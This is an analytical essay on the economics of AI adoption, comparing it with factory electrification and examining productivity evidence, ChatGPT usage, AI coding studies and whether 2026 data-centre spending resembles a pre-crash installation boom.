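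In the next arrangement, group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, builders could put up light, single-storey factories and place the machines in the order materials passed through them. Managers could also alter one department without stopping the rest. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) dates the wide use of this layout to the 1920s.

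The table combines David's figure for 1899 and David and Wright's later ones with Devine's productivity data, rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 220 | 107 |

Most of the rise in adoption came before 1919, but output per hour grew by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten.

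Factory owners had good reasons to wait. Suppose an old factory costs $90 per unit to run, while a new electric one would cost $70 to run plus $30 for the building and machines. The owner of the old factory has already paid for it, so he compares $90 with $100 and keeps it. Someone who needs a new factory anyway might have to pay $115 per unit for an old-style one, so he would build the electric one for $100. A better layout therefore spreads only as old factories wear out or as demand grows enough to justify new ones, as happened in the investment boom of the 1920s. Grid electricity had also become much cheaper after about 1914.

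Labour also became more expensive as factories electrified. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright think this pushed employers to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. They also credit electricity, for two reasons. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause, and output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most. Higher wages alone could explain the first finding, but it is harder to see why they would produce the second.

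### General-purpose technologies and the J-curve

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions in those industries. The term overlaps with Perez's "technological revolution", which refers to a cluster of technologies, but it usually refers to a single one. It is also a loose term. David and Wright point out that lists of general-purpose technologies have grown to include lasers, railways and the factory system, and they doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

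AI plausibly qualifies, and if it does, the example of electricity suggests a long wait for productivity gains. The wait may be getting shorter, though three cases are weak evidence of a trend. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports that steam power added little to British growth until after 1830, and that computers raised productivity faster than steam had. He expects AI to raise it faster than either steam or electricity did, though this will still depend on new ways of organising work.

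*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains the delay as a measurement problem. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to redesign its processes, train people and write software. The statistics include the wages paid for this work but leave out most of the valuable assets it creates, because the accounts don't record them as investment.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the firm around AI. Each year, their work creates an asset worth $1 million, the value of the goods they would otherwise have made. Each $1 million of this asset raises later output by $150,000 a year.

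| Year | Goods produced ($m) | Unmeasured investment ($m) | Both together ($m) | Measured growth | Growth including the investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | −10.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 9.15 | 1.00 | 10.15 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 10.30 | 0 | 10.30 | 12.6% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 10.30 | 0 | 10.30 | 0% | 0% |

The number of workers stays the same, so measured output per worker falls by 10% and then rises by 12.6%. These figures overstate how badly, and later how well, the firm was doing. Plotted over time, the fall and later rise look like a J.

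The figures for year 3 flatter the firm in another way. Economists estimate total factor productivity as whatever growth is left over after they have accounted for inputs:

$$g_A=g_Y-s_Kg_K-s_Ng_N$$

Here $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, $s_K$ and $s_N$ are capital's and labour's shares of income, and $g_A$ is the growth of total factor productivity. If statisticians don't know about the $2 million asset, they leave it out of $g_K$ and credit its whole return to $g_A$. If $2 million of ordinary machinery would have earned 10%, $200,000 of the extra $300,000 is a normal return on capital, and only $100,000 is a real gain in efficiency.

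Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the hidden assets across the economy. If investors value a company at much more than its buildings and machines would cost to replace, the difference may be the value of its software, training and processes. On this basis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put American total factor productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. That implies the official figures missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year between those dates. American labour productivity growth slowed by more than one point after 2004, so hidden investment would not explain most of the slowdown.

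The method also relies on investors pricing shares correctly. If a bubble doubles the price of technology shares, the formula will count the increase as new hidden capital. That makes the method awkward for measuring the effect of AI while people disagree about whether AI shares are overpriced.

### Real losses in American manufacturing

In the example above, the dip is mostly an accounting error. But McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found that adopting AI can also lower a factory's actual productivity for a while. They worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers in 2017 and 2021, and linked the answers to records of output and employment. The surveys predate ChatGPT, and most of the systems made predictions or recommendations from data, such as cameras that spot faulty products.

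McElheran and colleagues found that plants scoring one standard deviation higher on their index of AI use had total factor productivity about 1.3% lower than similar plants. This comparison could mislead if weaker or stronger plants were more likely to adopt AI, so they also estimated the effect for plants whose decision to adopt depended on the availability of AI skills. The loss for those plants was roughly 44%. They don't consider this typical, because the estimate excludes digitally advanced businesses that would have adopted AI anyway. An estimate that large is better evidence that the effect was negative than of its size.

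The plants showed physical signs of disruption. Half-finished goods piled up, spending on industrial robots rose and employment fell. Older plants did worst. About half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well before, which is a real loss that correcting the accounting would not remove.

Early adopters later grew faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. But this applies only to businesses that survived, so it leaves out any that closed partly because of the initial losses. McElheran and colleagues also don't know what year each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022. They can show a dip and some later growth, but not how long the dip lasts or when the investment pays for itself.

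### ChatGPT's weekly users

The number of people who use ChatGPT is the most widely quoted measure of AI adoption. OpenAI publishes the figure irregularly, usually when it reaches a round number, so the monthly increases below are approximate.

| Date | Weekly users (millions) | Users added per month since the previous count (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 | – |
| August 2024 | 200 | 10 |
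| December 2024 | 300 | 30 |
| End of March 2025 | 500 | 50 |
| Early August 2025 | 700 | 50 |
| October 2025 | 800 | 50 |
| Late February 2026 | 900 | 20 |
| July 2026 | Almost 1,000 | 20 |

The counts for November 2023 and December 2024 come from Search Engine Land, a trade publication. The August 2024 count comes from the blog of the programmer Simon Willison, who also remarks that OpenAI rarely releases such numbers (Willison, 2024). Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Nick Turley for both March and August 2025. WERSM's *ChatGPT hits 800 million weekly active users* reports the October figure, and eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) reports the February one. The latest count comes from leaked internal company figures. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven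 months late* (2026).

This series does seem to have an inflection point. ChatGPT gained about 50 million users a month through most of 2025 and less than half as many afterwards. It grew fastest between 300 and 800 million users. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, which would put the ceiling between 600 million and 1.6 billion users. ChatGPT has already passed the lower part of that range.

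A single logistic curve fits the earlier years badly, though, because ChatGPT's percentage growth rose instead of falling. Samaa TV's *ChatGPT hits 700M weekly users, over 4x from last year* gives annual growth of 2.5 times in the summer of 2024 and more than four times in the summer of 2025. By July 2026 it had fallen to about 1.4 times. Growth probably accelerated partly because the product improved and appealed to more people, which can raise the curve's ceiling as well as its speed. Further improvements could do the same. About six billion people use the internet, but the user counts don't show how many of them would eventually want a chatbot.

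Even if ChatGPT has passed its inflection point, AI chatbots as a group may not have. Muppidi reported in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that Google's Gemini was gaining a larger share of app downloads after late November 2025. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini slows ChatGPT's growth without slowing the adoption of AI. Muppidi's headline also suggests that ChatGPT was close to 900 million users well before OpenAI announced that figure in February. If so, growth stayed fast until about the end of the year and then almost stopped for two months, making the curve less smooth than it appears in the table.

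### The share of firms

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked whether they had used AI in producing goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, and the share jumped to nearly twice the old level. That jump came from the change of wording, so joining the two series would overstate the growth in adoption.

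The share on the new question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). That is half a percentage point a month, compared with about a quarter of a point on the old question. Some of the difference must come from the new question's broader wording, but neither series shows signs of levelling off.

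If every firm could eventually use AI and adoption follows a logistic curve, a rise from 18% to 22% of American firms in eight months implies that half will use it by about the beginning of 2030. Rounding alone could move that date to anywhere from early 2029, if the actual rise was from 17.5% to 22.5%, to 2031, if it was from 18.5% to 21.5%.

The share of firms using AI also gives a café with five employees the same weight as a supermarket chain. *Understanding AI and Productivity*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, instead weighted firms by employment and checked whether productivity growth had picked up more in sectors that had adopted more AI by 2025. The results were mixed. Mixed results are consistent with a lag like the one in David's factories, but also with AI not raising productivity much.

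### How much people use it

Counts of people and firms measure how many use AI (the extensive margin), but not how much each uses it (the intensive margin). Early surveys suggested that most use was light. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that 22.8% of American manufacturing plants used some AI in 2021, but that the share was far lower once they accounted for how much each plant used it. In August 2025, ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users were sending more than three billion messages a day, or about four each, though the number varied a great deal between users.

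Much of this use has little to do with work. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of a study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, reports that people increasingly used the chatbot for personal matters. Good advice about a rash or a recipe helps the person who gets it, but it does not raise national output unless someone pays for something.

Professional programmers are at the other extreme. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with several hundred engineers and no limit on their use of AI tools. Spending on Claude Code, an AI coding tool made by Anthropic, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, a twentyfold increase with no inflection. Most of these developers would have counted as AI users throughout, so a forecaster who looked only at user counts would miss this growth. Spending overstates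 the growth in useful work, though, if newer systems use more computing on each task.

### From code to finished software

Software is the best place to look for an effect on output, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In June 2025, the chief technology officer at the company that He and colleagues studied told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added.

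They got there in ten months. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The announcement itself made little difference. Developers submitted about 12% more when they started using AI, and the gain grew with practice to about 50% after three months and 100% after nine. Unlike the manufacturers, they had no initial dip.

He and colleagues' main estimate of AI's effect is lower, at 1.46 times as many pull requests, because it excludes the part of the rise that affected everyone at the company in the same months. Two other statistical methods, designed for people adopting at different times, gave gains of only about 14 to 18%, and one of these results could easily have been chance. He and colleagues argue that those methods wrongly count gains from heavier use in early 2026 as part of the company-wide rise. They may be right, but the disagreement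 leaves a wide range for the true effect.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This resembles the difference between a new electric factory and an old mill with a motor in the basement. The newer code also used more modern programming languages, which may explain part of the gap.

More code also meant more to review. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that engineers had to undo did not rise, which suggests that obvious faults did not become more common, but this measure would not reveal code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

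A pull request is still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, through three generations of AI tools. The first suggested the next lines as a programmer typed, the second worked alongside the programmer, and the third took on a whole task alone. With all three, developers recorded 180% more commits, which are saved batches of changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that other people can install.

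Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. Anything else that changed during the year could therefore look like an effect of AI, so they ran the same test on coding tools without AI as a check. A general change over the year would also not obviously explain why the gain shrinks at each step towards a finished product.

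Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release the code, and that more code is a poor substitute for their time. In a simplified version of their model, code $X$ and human effort $H$ combine to make finished software $Y$:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12X^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent of −3 corresponds to their estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The equal weights are only for illustration. If $X=H=1$, then $Y=1$. From that starting point, doubling the code raises $Y$ by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises $Y$ by 26%. An infinite amount of code also raises $Y$ by 26%, to the nearest per cent. If the result then passes through another stage of the same kind, unlimited code adds at most 10% to the final output.

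Finished software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues studied four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months after release did not. A larger share of new apps failed to attract a modest audience. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may have had no more time for apps than before. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where demand may be greater.

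Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a similar gap with a different method. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI now writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. By their estimate, this had raised programmers' quarterly output of code by only 3.6%. Much of what AI wrote must have replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

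Outside software, the evidence on results comes mainly from surveys of managers. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. A yes-or-no question cannot show whether the effect grew at companies that already had one, and managers may not know how much of their profit is due to AI. Competition can also pass the benefit to customers. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by 5% and lowers its prices to match, profits don't rise even though productivity does.

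### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects of AI will take decades, as those of electricity did. They distinguish between improving AI models, developing products that use them, and the spread of those products. However fast the models improve, people have to learn to use them and organisations have to change their rules and routines. Hospitals, banks and courts will also want evidence that a system is safe before they rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

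That survey is now two years old, and the twentyfold rise in spending at He's company shows how quickly light use can become heavy use. The argument about organisations has held up better. At that company, developers needed months of practice to double their output, and across GitHub the gains shrank wherever a person still had to act.

Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent can do some of the work of redesigning the workplace around it. It can document how an office handles an invoice, write the software to connect two old databases, and answer a new user's questions. In the earlier example, ten workers stopped making goods to reorganise the firm. If agents did half of the reorganising, only five workers would have to stop, and output in the first year would fall by 5% instead of 10%.

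He and colleagues recorded something close to this. When human reviewers could not keep up, the company used AI to review code rather than waiting to hire and train more people. The share of pull requests reviewed by an AI system rose from 19% to 84%, passing the share with a human review within months of the announcement. In the formula above, tenfold growth in code raised finished software by only 26% while human effort stayed the same. If AI tools also make each hour of human effort twice as productive, finished software rises to 2.5 times its original level. An improvement in the slow stages can therefore raise output more than a much larger improvement in writing code.

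Code review is an unusually easy case. Programmers can test code automatically and undo a bad change within minutes, and a software company can change its review process without anyone's permission. A hospital that wanted AI to approve prescriptions would have to deal with regulators, insurers and the question of who is liable for a mistake. An agent can draft the new procedure, but it can't make a regulator accept it or persuade a department head to give up half her staff. Agents also don't help much if managers see no reason to use AI. Manufacturers surveyed by McElheran and colleagues most often cited cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers, ahead of a lack of expertise.

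On this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that organisations will set the pace in most of the economy, but decades may be too long an estimate for industries that can check AI's work easily and reverse its mistakes. Adoption also doesn't require every old organisation to change. The new factory layout spread largely through new factories, and young plants coped better with industrial AI than old ones. If agents make it cheaper to start a firm, newcomers could replace slow incumbents before the incumbents reorganise. They would still need customers, though, and in 2025 and 2026 people had many more new apps to choose from but did not use them more than before.

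## Whether AI investment fits an installation period

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are the largest builders of AI data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by the four in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and $720–740 billion planned for the whole year. Many of their customers have yet to turn AI into higher profits, so the spending looks like Perez's installation period, when investors pay for infrastructure long before the economy can make full use of it. But the four companies are established and have so far paid mostly out of their own earnings, and Perez says that AI belongs to a revolution that began in 1971.

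### Perez's view of AI

In her March 2024 essay, Perez describes AI as part of the information revolution. That revolution began with microprocessors, computers and software, and the internet brought a leap in the 1990s. She writes that AI "may plausibly evolve as a third leap". She mainly compares AI to plastics. In the 1930s, chemical companies began making polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber on an industrial scale. These materials spread to almost every industry, made many skills obsolete and ruined several countries that had exported natural materials. Perez still counts them as part of the mass-production revolution, which was about halfway through when they appeared.

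She also gives the example of Bessemer steel, which improved trains and ships in the 1860s, in the middle of the railway age. Steel later became the key input of the next revolution. Perez denies that a sixth revolution has begun, but she leaves open that AI could likewise help to start one, perhaps together with biotechnology and new materials.

In a 2025 conversation with Lebdioui, Perez named three features that make a set of technologies a revolution: they raise productivity across the economy, draw on related skills and knowledge, and bring a new infrastructure that widens markets. AI may well raise productivity across the economy. On skills and knowledge, Perez groups it with electronics, computers, software and the internet, because expertise in each helps with the others. The infrastructure requirement is the hardest for AI to meet as a separate revolution. Railways let manufacturers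 reach new customers, whereas AI companies reach theirs over the internet. Data centres add computing capacity, but they do not open up markets in the same way.

In an August 2025 Financial Times column, reprinted in The Irish Times, John Thornhill quoted Perez as saying, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash." She also warned that a burst AI bubble could set off "gigantic instability", because global debt was more than three times world output and financial markets were caught up in speculation on assets such as cryptocurrency. It was Thornhill, not Perez, who described AI as still in a "manic installation phase". Two months later, Perez told Lebdioui that the world was living through the turning point, although in the same conversation she spoke of "this long installation period".

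Perez treats a crash as necessary but not sufficient for a golden age, and by her own account the crashes of 2000 and 2008 did not produce one. Her remark about crashes does not forecast when AI shares will fall.

Carlota Perez seems to have said little in public about the much larger boom of 2026. At the end of August that year, the newest dated entry in her *Interviews and Podcasts* was still the conversation with Lebdioui. In early December, her *Research Project* still listed her next book, *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, as a research project.

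### A sixth revolution, or the end of the fifth?

Many people in the industry think AI is starting a revolution of its own. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who calls the building of data centres the "beginning of a new industrial revolution". Salkunrakentaja's *Tekoäly on viides teollinen vallankumous* (2026), an article on a Finnish investment site, calls AI the fifth industrial revolution, but unlike Perez, it counts digitised factories as the fourth. Its main argument is that earlier revolutions replaced physical work while AI replaces mental work, but Perez already says this about computers.

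A better argument for a sixth revolution is that AI may have its own key input, as mass production had oil. Storm reports that the cost of processing a million tokens (pieces of words) with a language model fell from $20 in late 2022 to about $0.40 in August 2025. If almost every industry comes to rely on such cheap processing, it would fit Perez's definition. She could reply that it is only a new use of cheap microchips, although she did not treat cars as only a new use of cheap steel.

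The opposite view is that AI is a late product of a revolution that is nearly over. This follows from Ben Thompson's argument that the information revolution entered its deployment period soon after the dot-com crash and may since have matured. On this view, the large technology companies are spending on AI because they earn more than they can usefully invest in their older businesses.

Few people who hold these views spell out all of their consequences, but Perez's phases suggest what each would mean for investors.

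| Place of AI | Length of the boom | Who profits | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a sixth revolution | Two or three decades of installation | New AI companies and their backers | Yes, probably in the late 2030s or 2040s |
| Third leap of an unfinished fifth | Until the next crash, which could come at any time | Financiers first, then producers and a wider public if governments act | Yes, before any golden age |
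| Late extension of a mature fifth | Until the main markets fill | Established technology companies | Possible but not necessary |

The dates in the first row are based on the assumption that the sixth revolution began with ChatGPT in 2022. In Perez's earlier revolutions, the turning point came 15 to 29 years after the start, which would put the next one between 2037 and 2051. Daily Maverick's *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break* (2026) treats AI as having its own installation phase and argues that this phase is nearly over. If it began with ChatGPT, it would be by far the shortest on record. Someone who believes in a sixth revolution could more easily treat a crash in 2027 as an early setback, like the end of Britain's first railway mania in the 1830s, than as the turning point.

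A crash would therefore do little to decide between the three views, and it would not show that AI was part of a technological revolution. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) draws on a study of nearly 800 technologies, which found about 200 booms that required a lot of physical construction. Three in four of these booms ended in a bust, and share prices in those busts fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. The busts included bicycles in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s, neither of which started one of Perez's five revolutions. How companies pay for AI is better evidence, because in Perez's theory the money comes from different sources in the installation and deployment periods.

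### From profits to borrowed money

Amazon and Microsoft are production capital by most definitions, and Perez expects production capital to lead only in the deployment period. In October 2025, the four companies expected to spend about $380 billion that year, according to Storm. By January 2026 they were planning to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and by October $720–740 billion. The last figure may not cover only calendar 2026, because udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, a Taiwanese news report, gives Microsoft's $170 billion as a forecast for the twelve months to June 2027.

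$730 billion is a little over 2% of American national output, and some of it goes to other countries. British railway companies spent about 7% of national income in 1847. But the railways raised that money from shareholders, many of whom were paying for their shares in instalments, while the technology companies already had large profits from advertising, software and online shopping.

Those profits no longer leave much cash after capital spending. ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, an Israeli report on the October 2026 results, puts Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, at $9.1 billion for the quarter. Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion, so its operations must have produced about $60.5 billion, and 85% of that went into buildings and equipment. Microsoft's free cash flow fell by 27% to $18.6 billion. Free cash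 flow was still positive at both companies, so Daily Maverick's claim that profits and cash flow are not funding the spending was wrong for them.

The largest AI spenders may need outside financing in 2027. Daily Maverick cites a Capital Economics forecast that the combined free cash flow of the four largest will turn negative that year. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a similar estimate from Bank of America, in which the large cloud companies spend up to $1,163 billion, $163 billion more than their operations bring in. Cash from operations would cover about 86% of that spending, before any dividends or share buybacks.

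Borrowing has already risen sharply. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Storm estimates that large AI companies borrowed an average of $32 billion a year in this way between 2015 and 2024. Companies can also borrow for reasons other than data centres, so some of the increase may not have gone into AI.

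Some of the debt is not on the technology companies' own balance sheets. For its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, Meta set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, which put in about $3 billion for an 80% stake. The venture then sold $27 billion of bonds. Storm says that bonds sold through such vehicles can pay two to three percentage points more than a strong company would normally pay. On $27 billion, two points would add $540 million a year in interest. He thinks Meta accepts the extra cost to keep the debt off its books. Meta still bears risk, however, because Blue Owl has a guarantee in case the partnership fails.

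The investor Ruchir Sharma made a similar point in Foreign Affairs in October 2026. Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese version of his essay, reports that leases and other hidden debts could add about $3 trillion over the next ten years. Sharma expects rising bond yields to end the boom. AI companies would be vulnerable to higher yields because their share prices depend on high expected growth. In the share-price formula $P = D/(r-g)$, $D$ is next year's dividend, $r$ is the required return and $g$ is expected growth. If higher bond yields raise $r$ from 8% to 9%, a share with expected growth of 5.5% loses 29% of its value, while one with expected growth of 3% loses 17%.

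Higher yields also hurt companies that must keep borrowing to build. CoreWeave and Nebius, for example, build computing capacity and rent it to companies such as Microsoft. According to udn, their shares had already been unsettled for weeks in October because investors feared borrowing would become too expensive or lenders would withdraw.

The AI boom began largely with production capital, though financial capital's share is now growing. This fits poorly with Perez's usual account, in which financiers back newcomers because established firms will not. OpenAI and Anthropic fit that account better, because investors paid for much of their growth. The boom could still be an installation period, since established railway companies also overbuilt in the 1840s to protect their territory.

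### Revenue, and where it comes from

The AI boom looks less like Perez's frenzy phase when judged by demand. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. They point out that in earlier booms that went bust, companies had built ahead of demand from paying customers.

It will be harder for revenue to cover the data centres that companies have committed to build over the next two years. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow by 64% a year to do so, which would multiply it by about 2.7 in two years. If it grew by 30% a year, it would cover only 63% of the cost, although companies could still cancel orders for chips that suppliers had not delivered.

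Reported sales are growing quickly. ynet reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion and revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose 48% to $33.2 billion. Not all of this revenue comes from AI. Minval Politika's *Глобальный крах бума искусственного интеллекта*, a Russian version of Sharma's essay, says AI companies have three times the revenue that earlier digital technologies, such as the internet and mobile apps, had at a comparable stage. Sharma still thinks AI is a bubble, partly because of who is paying.

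AI companies are among the biggest customers for cloud computing, and their suppliers are often their investors. In September 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to lease millions of Nvidia's chips. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales before any outside customer has paid for anything. If the AI company then earns $10 billion from subscribers, the investment has helped a customer grow; otherwise, the chip maker has in effect paid for its own sales. Warren and Gildea's 143% is reassuring only to the extent that the money comes from outside these arrangements.

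Sales by OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore important, but the recent figures are uncertain. Reuters relied on one unnamed source for *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), and Axios relied on unnamed sources for *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Only seven weeks before the Axios report, The Business Times had put OpenAI's figure at just over $40 billion. All three figures are run-rates, which scale up a recent month or quarter to a full year, so neither company has necessarily earned that much in any twelve months. Both companies earn some of their revenue from other technology companies.

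### Chips, track and fibre

AI chips lose their value much faster than the railway track and optical fibre built during earlier bubbles. Storm puts the useful life of AI servers at three to five years, and warns that new generations of chips may make them uneconomic within two or three years.

How long the chips last has a large effect on profits. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips and earns $30 billion a year from them after paying for electricity and staff. If the chips last five years, they lose $20 billion of value a year and the company makes a profit of $10 billion. If they last two and a half years, they lose $40 billion a year and the company loses $10 billion. An outsider cannot tell which lifespan is right until the chips have aged, so a company that assumes too long a life can overstate its profits until then.

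Chips and other short-lived equipment are also taking a larger share of the spending. At Microsoft they accounted for about 75% of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, up from 50% a year earlier, according to udn. Microsoft says it is favouring equipment that can generate revenue quickly. That makes sense for the company, but a smaller share of the money goes into buildings and power connections that a later owner could use for decades.

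An outdated chip can still make money. Suppose a chip costs 10 cents an hour to run and rents for $2. Then a new model does ten times as much work for the same rent and running cost, so the old chip can rent for only 20 cents. Its owner may never recover the purchase price, but still gains 10 cents an hour by running it, and someone who bought it cheaply after a bankruptcy could make a good return. But if electricity is so scarce that only one of the chips can run, the owner would replace the old chip with the new one and earn $1.90 an hour instead of 10 cents.

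If AI companies overbuild and then crash, they would probably leave the economy with less lasting infrastructure than the railways did. The economy might also recover sooner, because a surplus of chips disappears within a few years if nobody replaces them, while a surplus railway line can hold down fares for decades.

### Storm's argument that the boom must fail

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, goes much further than Perez. In December 2025, he argued that the data-centre boom was certain to fail, for four reasons:

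- Customers will never pay enough to cover the cost.
- Companies will have to borrow heavily against chips that soon lose their value.
- Suppliers of power and equipment cannot keep up with the planned construction.
- Making language models larger already brings diminishing returns and will not produce general intelligence.

The first reason rests partly on JP Morgan's estimate that AI companies would need $650 billion of annual revenue to earn a 10% return on their investments up to 2030. That is equivalent to $35 a month from each of 1.5 billion iPhone users. Storm thinks this is impossible, but at one point he treats the industry-wide figure as OpenAI's own target.

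He also underestimates the number of OpenAI's paying customers. He writes that 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users subscribe, and gives this as about four million people, but it is 40 million. At $20 a month, they would pay $9.6 billion a year, more than three times the roughly $3 billion he attributes to paying ChatGPT users.

Revenue since then has been much stronger than he expected. He put OpenAI's at about $13 billion for 2025. Even if the run-rate Axios reported is double the true figure, OpenAI is now earning more than two and a half times that much a year. The reported run-rates of OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $135 billion, a fifth of JP Morgan's target. That sum would have to grow by nearly 50% a year for four years to reach the target by the end of 2030. This would be very difficult but not impossible, and other companies also sell AI.

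Storm has a stronger point about costs. He cites estimates that OpenAI spent more than $12.4 billion over seven quarters running its models on Microsoft's computers, while its revenue was at least $6.8 billion, and concludes that it must have lost about $5.6 billion. Since the revenue figure is a minimum, that is the largest loss these numbers allow, but it leaves out staff and training. He adds that cheaper tokens do not help, because a typical business query used about 220 tokens in 2021 and 22,000 in 2025. At the token prices he gives, the cost of a query would have risen from 0.4 to 0.9 cents. A company can afford that if customers pay more than twice as much for the better answer.

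Events since December 2025 partly support him on borrowing and construction. Companies have issued far more debt, and Microsoft spent less than planned in the third quarter of 2026 because other cloud firms delivered computing capacity late. But his argument about construction weakens his argument about revenue. He expects a surplus of data centres to start a price war, but he also expects shortages of turbines, electricians and power connections to prevent companies from building data centres. Shortages would delay revenue, but they would also limit the surplus and help keep prices up.

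In hindsight, Storm's weakest claim is that AI models had reached a wall. In July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). This result does not show that AI is reliable enough for a hospital, which Storm also doubts. But some customers are clearly willing to pay for AI, such as the software company whose spending on Claude Code rose twentyfold in nine months.

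Storm may still be right that many investors will lose money. Companies can build too much of something useful, as the railways did, and a price war could pass most of the benefit to customers. But his evidence supports a serious risk of a crash, not his claim that there is "no world" in which the spending pays off.

### What would count as a turning point?

Evidence of a crash would be clearer if lenders refused to refinance data centres, companies cancelled chip orders because they lacked customers, and new owners bought computing capacity for much less than it cost to build. A fall in share prices would not be enough. LaC News24 reports that Alphabet's shares lost more than 12% in one day after its October 2026 results, but the company kept its spending plans. Microsoft's lower forecast is not a sign of a crash either, since the company blamed late deliveries.

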